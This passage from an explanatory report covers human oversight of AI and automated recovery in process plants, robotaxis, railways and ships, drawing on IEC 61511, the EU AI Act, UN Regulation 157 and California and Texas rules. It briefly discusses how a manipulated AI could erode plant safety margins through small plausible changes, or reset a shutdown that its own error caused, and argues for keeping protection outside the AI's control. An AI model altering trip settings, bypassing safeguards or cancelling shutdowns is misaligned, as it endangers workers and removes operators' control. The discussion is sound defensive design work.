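| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk AI | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it |
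| UN rules of June 2026 | Fully autonomous driving | Probably not yet in force |
| California DMV rules | Driverless vehicles | Binding; phased in since April 2026 |
| Texas law | Commercial driverless vehicles | Enforceable since 28 May 2026 |
| IMO code | Autonomous ships | No mandatory code before 2032 |

### Showing how hard the automation is working

Bainbridge and Norman wanted operators to see how much the automation was compensating for. None of the sources in the table specifically requires a plant to display how much margin a controller has left. Article 14 comes closest, requiring that overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system for anomalies and unexpected performance. CISA and its partners recommend tracking an AI system's performance on live displays, ideally on the screens operators already use.

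A useful display compares the controller's effort with the effort that current conditions should require. In the leaking tank from the theory section, the process uses 60 litres a minute, so an inflow of 70 means that 10 litres a minute are unaccounted for. The display can also estimate how long the margin will last:

T = (u_max − u)/r,

where u is the controller's present output, u_max is its limit and r is the rate at which the output is rising. Ten minutes into the leak, the inflow is 70 litres a minute, the limit is 100 and the inflow is rising by 1 litre a minute every minute. The margin will therefore last another 30 minutes.

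Flight recorders provide the best evidence for such a warning, which could have given the China Airlines crew at least 100 seconds' notice. Licensed nuclear crews also performed better with displays of what individual automated components were doing, but displays of automated procedures did not improve their performance.

An AI planner could make an alarm on the cooling valve less useful. If the planner lowers the inlet flow to a fouled reactor, the valve closes a little, so the alarm does not sound while the deposit grows. The display therefore also has to show which targets the planner has changed and how much production the plant has lost as a result.

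The main objection is that operators already have too many alarms. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors. They advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A hypothetical plant with 200 controllers, each masking a fault once every four years, has 50 real faults a year. If each controller's effort alarm sounds falsely once a month, there are 2,400 false alarms a year and only 1 alarm in 49 is real. If each sounds falsely once every two years, 1 in 3 is real.

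Besides waiting longer before sounding an alarm, designers can sort warnings by how soon the equipment will reach its limit. A valve that will reach its limit in ten minutes needs an audible alarm, while one that has settled at a slightly unusual position can go on the next day's maintenance list. This addresses much of the objection, but someone has to determine how much effort is normal for each controller and read the list.

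### Requiring a person to reset after a protective shutdown

Under IEC 61511, a process that the safety system has shut down must stay in its safe state until a reset, unless the plant's safety specification says otherwise. Designers can specify a manual, semi-automatic or automatic reset, so a person does not always have to perform it. UN Regulation No. 157 is stricter. A car that has stopped itself because its driver did not respond must not move off again without manual input.

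In a plant, an operator would typically find out why the system tripped, confirm that the cause is gone, and then press the reset. The reset should only remove the block on starting the equipment. Starting it should require a separate command, so that nobody restarts a pump by accident. An AI controller should not be able to send the reset, because it could then cancel a shutdown that its own mistake had caused.

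The Cruise crash is the clearest argument for this rule, because a robotaxi that needed a person's permission to move would have stayed where it first stopped at least until someone answered. The Cambrian line shows the rule's limit. A deliberate reset gives people time to check, but the screen used by the signallers who did the reset showed incorrect information.

For cars, the rule can conflict with the duty to clear the road. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to describe how a car with a failed driving system can stop safely, including by moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes where practicable. Moving makes sense when a sensor fails on a freeway, but not when a person may be under the car.

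A manual reset also has a drawback when other people depend on the equipment. Data centres in Virginia, for example, stayed off the grid for hours until staff reconnected them. An automatic reset is reasonable in such cases if the equipment can verify that the supply is stable and if the sites do not all reconnect at once.

### Keeping protection separate from the AI

Process plants have long kept the system that controls a process separate from the system that shuts it down. IEC 61511 requires designers to consider how the two systems depend on each other. It does not allow the systems to share a device whose failure would both create a danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

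Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, applies this principle to AI. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, distinguishes what an AI system can do from what it is authorised to change. In Koelemij's view, AI may advise and optimise but should not be able to alter shutdown logic, change trip settings or bypass safeguards. Otherwise, someone who manipulated the AI could make a series of small changes that each look plausible but together leave the plant with little margin.

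This is one expert's argument, but Alhazmi's simulations produced a similar sequence without an attacker, when five approved changes together drained a vessel. The simulated plant then shut down, the response that protection outside the AI's control is meant to provide.

In practice, the protective system has its own sensors, logic and valves. The AI can receive data from it but cannot send it commands. CISA and its partners also prefer designs that send data out of the control network rather than give the AI a permanent connection into it.

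Keeping the protective system separate from the control system can make accidents much rarer. Under IEC 61511, designers must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in about 11 years. Suppose that such failures occur once in 10 years and that the protective system fails to respond to 1 in 100 of them. An accident then occurs about once in 1,000 years. If 5% of the control failures also disable the protection, for example through a shared sensor, an accident occurs about once in 168 years. A better AI controller would reduce the number of control failures, but with a shared sensor, each remaining failure would still be much more likely to cause an accident.

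The plant has to buy and test a second set of instruments, and each one can cause a needless shutdown. Separation also doesn't ensure that the protective action is right. For example, the Dali's engine protection worked as designed but left the ship without propulsion near a bridge.

CISA and its partners also recommend a way to switch from AI back to conventional automation or manual control at set thresholds. The plant then has to maintain the old controller and keep its operators in practice, which offsets some of the savings expected from AI.

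Separation is harder in a driverless car, where a collision monitor may depend on the same learned perception software as the driving system (see the theory section). California requires manufacturers to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop if its driving system cannot carry out its own fallback, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Such a stop can be simple enough for separate equipment to perform, but it may leave the car in a traffic lane.

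### Checking safety data before resuming

This rule comes mainly from the railway investigations. IEC 61511 covers the reset of a safety system, but a correct reset is not enough if the data it depends on are missing. California has a related but narrower rule that manufacturers must not let a customer-owned or leased car drive itself until it has the latest validated software and map updates, according to the California DMV. That rule would not have corrected the map error in the Cruise crash, because Cruise owned the car and the mistake was in the map.

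The check should read the data back from the equipment that will act on them and compare them with a separately stored list. Even a simple count could have revealed the loss on the Cambrian line, where the signalling computer held none of the seven temporary speed limits that should have been in force. The count would have had to come from that computer's memory, because the signallers' screen still showed all seven. The interim remedy was an independent check combined with a second restart, used until engineers could store the limits in permanent memory.

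An AI planner needs the same kind of check after a restart. The software should confirm valve positions from sensors on the valves rather than from a saved record. It should also confirm the operating limits and the model version. Engineers can test the check by corrupting an entry and seeing whether the system refuses to start.

Waiting for verified data delays trains. A railway can reduce the delay by running trains at the lowest speed limit on the line until the check is complete. At 30 km/h, a train takes 40 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, compared with 15 minutes at 80 km/h, but people can still travel, and an error in the data cannot make the train exceed the lower speed.

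Where the equipment cannot safely wait, as on the drifting Dali, power has to come first and a full check of the data afterwards.

### Matching human authority to the time available

A person can have authority over an automated recovery in three ways. Under approval, the software waits until someone agrees. Under a veto, it acts after a set delay unless someone stops it. With notice afterwards, it acts at once and reports what it did. The practical difference is that if nobody responds in time, the software keeps waiting under approval but acts under the other two.

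Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, without prescribing a particular form. The people in charge must be able to override the system's output and stop the system safely. CISA and its partners go further and advise plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. IMO working groups drafting the code for autonomous ships agreed that every such ship should have a human master, possibly on shore, with the means to intervene.

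Approval is meaningful only if the operator has time to notice the request, understand the situation, decide and act before recovery becomes impossible. In the Berlin experiments, trained students took an average of 21 to 28 seconds to identify a fault even when an aid had displayed a diagnosis. An operator with ten seconds can press a button but will usually have to trust the software, so the log would record what is in effect the software's decision as the operator's.

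A veto can also be useless if operators have too little time to use it, as when the Dali's crew had six seconds to cancel the engine shutdown. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated car prompts the driver to take over and must allow at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, unless a severe failure requires an immediate stop. If the driver does not respond, the system keeps control of the car while bringing it to a stop.

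An invented example shows why the default matters. Suppose an AI planner's proposals are right 95% of the time and the operator answers 40 of every 100 requests in time. If the software needs approval to act, it does nothing in the other 60 cases, including 57 in which the proposal was right. If it acts unless vetoed, it acts in all 60, including 3 in which the proposal was wrong. For these unanswered requests, requiring approval is better only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as failing to take a right one. That may be true of moving a car with someone underneath but is unlikely to be true of starting a spare pump.

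| Time left for recovery | Suitable authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Act, then notify | Pulling an aircraft up before it hits the ground |
| About a minute or more | Mild, reversible action with a veto | Reducing the feed to an overheating reactor |
| Long enough for a real check | Approval | Switching a plant to a different operating route |

These boundaries depend on the task, because an operator handling several alarms needs longer than a student handling one fault. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a wrong estimate of the time left. Engineers therefore have to work out the deadlines for likely faults in advance and allow for uncertainty, which takes a lot of work for a large plant.

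Another approach is to adjust the degree of automation to the state of the operator. The software takes over more of the work when, for example, the operator is overloaded or performing poorly. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that this generally improved task performance and people's understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped them recognise and recover from the automation's failures.

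These findings are encouraging, but the review is not regulatory guidance and found few guidelines for designing such systems. A change of authority during an emergency could also leave operators unsure who is in control. Operators can more easily practise fixed arrangements for known faults.

### Planning for many requests for help at once

California's rules respond to problems that emergency crews had with robotaxis. During the San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. Since 1 July 2026, each company has had to provide a telephone line for emergency officials, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. Those staff must know what the vehicle is doing.

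Manufacturers must also monitor each driverless car's connection through a redundant communications network and describe what the car will do if the link fails. This requirement addresses the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size or where it operates, which could keep the number of cars in line with the number of staff.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, so the cars' own requests can still form a queue. If 800 cars each need 30 seconds of help, 20 assistants would need 20 minutes to finish the 400 minutes of work. Finishing in two minutes would take 200 assistants, and few companies would pay so many people to wait for a rare emergency. Cars that can leave the road without help are a more practical solution.

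Local officials can also declare an area closed during an emergency. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to the California DMV. A stalled car cannot leave, and sometimes a car should not move. SFMTA describes five or six robotaxis that stopped close to an overturned vehicle, where any movement by the robotaxis could have injured the vehicle's occupants or the firefighters. The firefighters could not quickly confirm that each robotaxi would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients.

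California now requires that remote assistants be able to immobilise a car. But a firefighter who has to contact staff separately about six cars, at 30 seconds' wait each, would spend three minutes just waiting. One command that holds every car near the scene would be more useful.

The state's new reporting rules may also miss much of the problem. A company must report an immobilisation if a car stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely, and must state whether several of its cars were immobilised at once. But in the San Francisco power cut, more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Under this definition, a similar event would produce only about 60 reports, and a car that blocked a street for forty minutes while waiting for advice might not be reported at all.

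Texas requires less. A company must give the state a plan for emergency services that includes how to reach a support specialist while the vehicle is operating, but the law sets no response time. Each vehicle must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The Texas Legislature defines that condition much as SAE International does, so a stop in a traffic lane could qualify. TxDMV says it is unlikely to act on complaints about vehicles unless their operation could result in serious injury or death, so the owner of a robotaxi that only causes a traffic jam will probably keep the right to operate.

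If a brief power failure at an industrial plant leads an AI system to propose 20 recoveries at once, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each needs ten minutes to review them all. The plant should decide beforehand which recoveries the software may carry out without approval and which it should show first.

### Should a person have to authorise recovery?

Those who favour human authorisation argue that people can notice what designers left out. O'Hara and Higgins write that some decisions should involve human judgement because their consequences are so serious. They also expect people to handle unforeseen events and to be the last line of defence when automation fails. CISA and its partners add that people are ultimately responsible for safety, whatever tools they use.

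The argument for automatic recovery is that people are often too slow and are poor at catching the machine's mistakes. The Air Force's ground-collision system saves pilots because it acts without waiting for the pilot to respond. Many students in the Berlin experiments followed a wrong automated diagnosis even when they had enough time. The process industry already accepts this argument for shutdowns, since a safety instrumented system normally closes a valve without waiting for anyone's approval.

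The value of asking a person for permission depends largely on whether they have information the software lacks. A plant operator can send a colleague to look at a valve, and the train driver in Wales knew the line well enough to question the cab display. A remote assistant who sees only video from a car's cameras may be unable to tell that someone is under the car. In that case, asking for permission adds delay but little protection.

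CISA and its partners also argue that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies. Whether it does depends on what those people do, because in the Berlin experiments only the students who kept controlling the oxygen themselves got better at it. To preserve these skills, operators have to do some of the work themselves or practise it separately.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as proven. Before a company can deploy light driverless vehicles, California requires 50,000 test miles at each stage and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October 2023 could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a 50,000-mile test would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one. The safety case therefore has to cover such events with simulations, staged tests and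 analysis. Covering them is easier for a recovery system that always makes the same manoeuvre than for an AI planner that may choose a different one each time.

Both sides can accept an automatic shutdown followed by a human decision to restart, so they disagree less than it first appears. Koelemij's proposal is compatible with this, since it keeps automatic protection outside the AI and lets people override the AI's control decisions. The harder case is an AI planner that would keep a faulty plant running when there are several minutes to decide. Current evidence favours requiring human approval in that case, with an automatic shutdown if nobody answers in time. In Alhazmi's simulations, full conventional control prevented every shutdown without an AI planner, so a plant with good conventional control would lose little by making the planner wait for approval.
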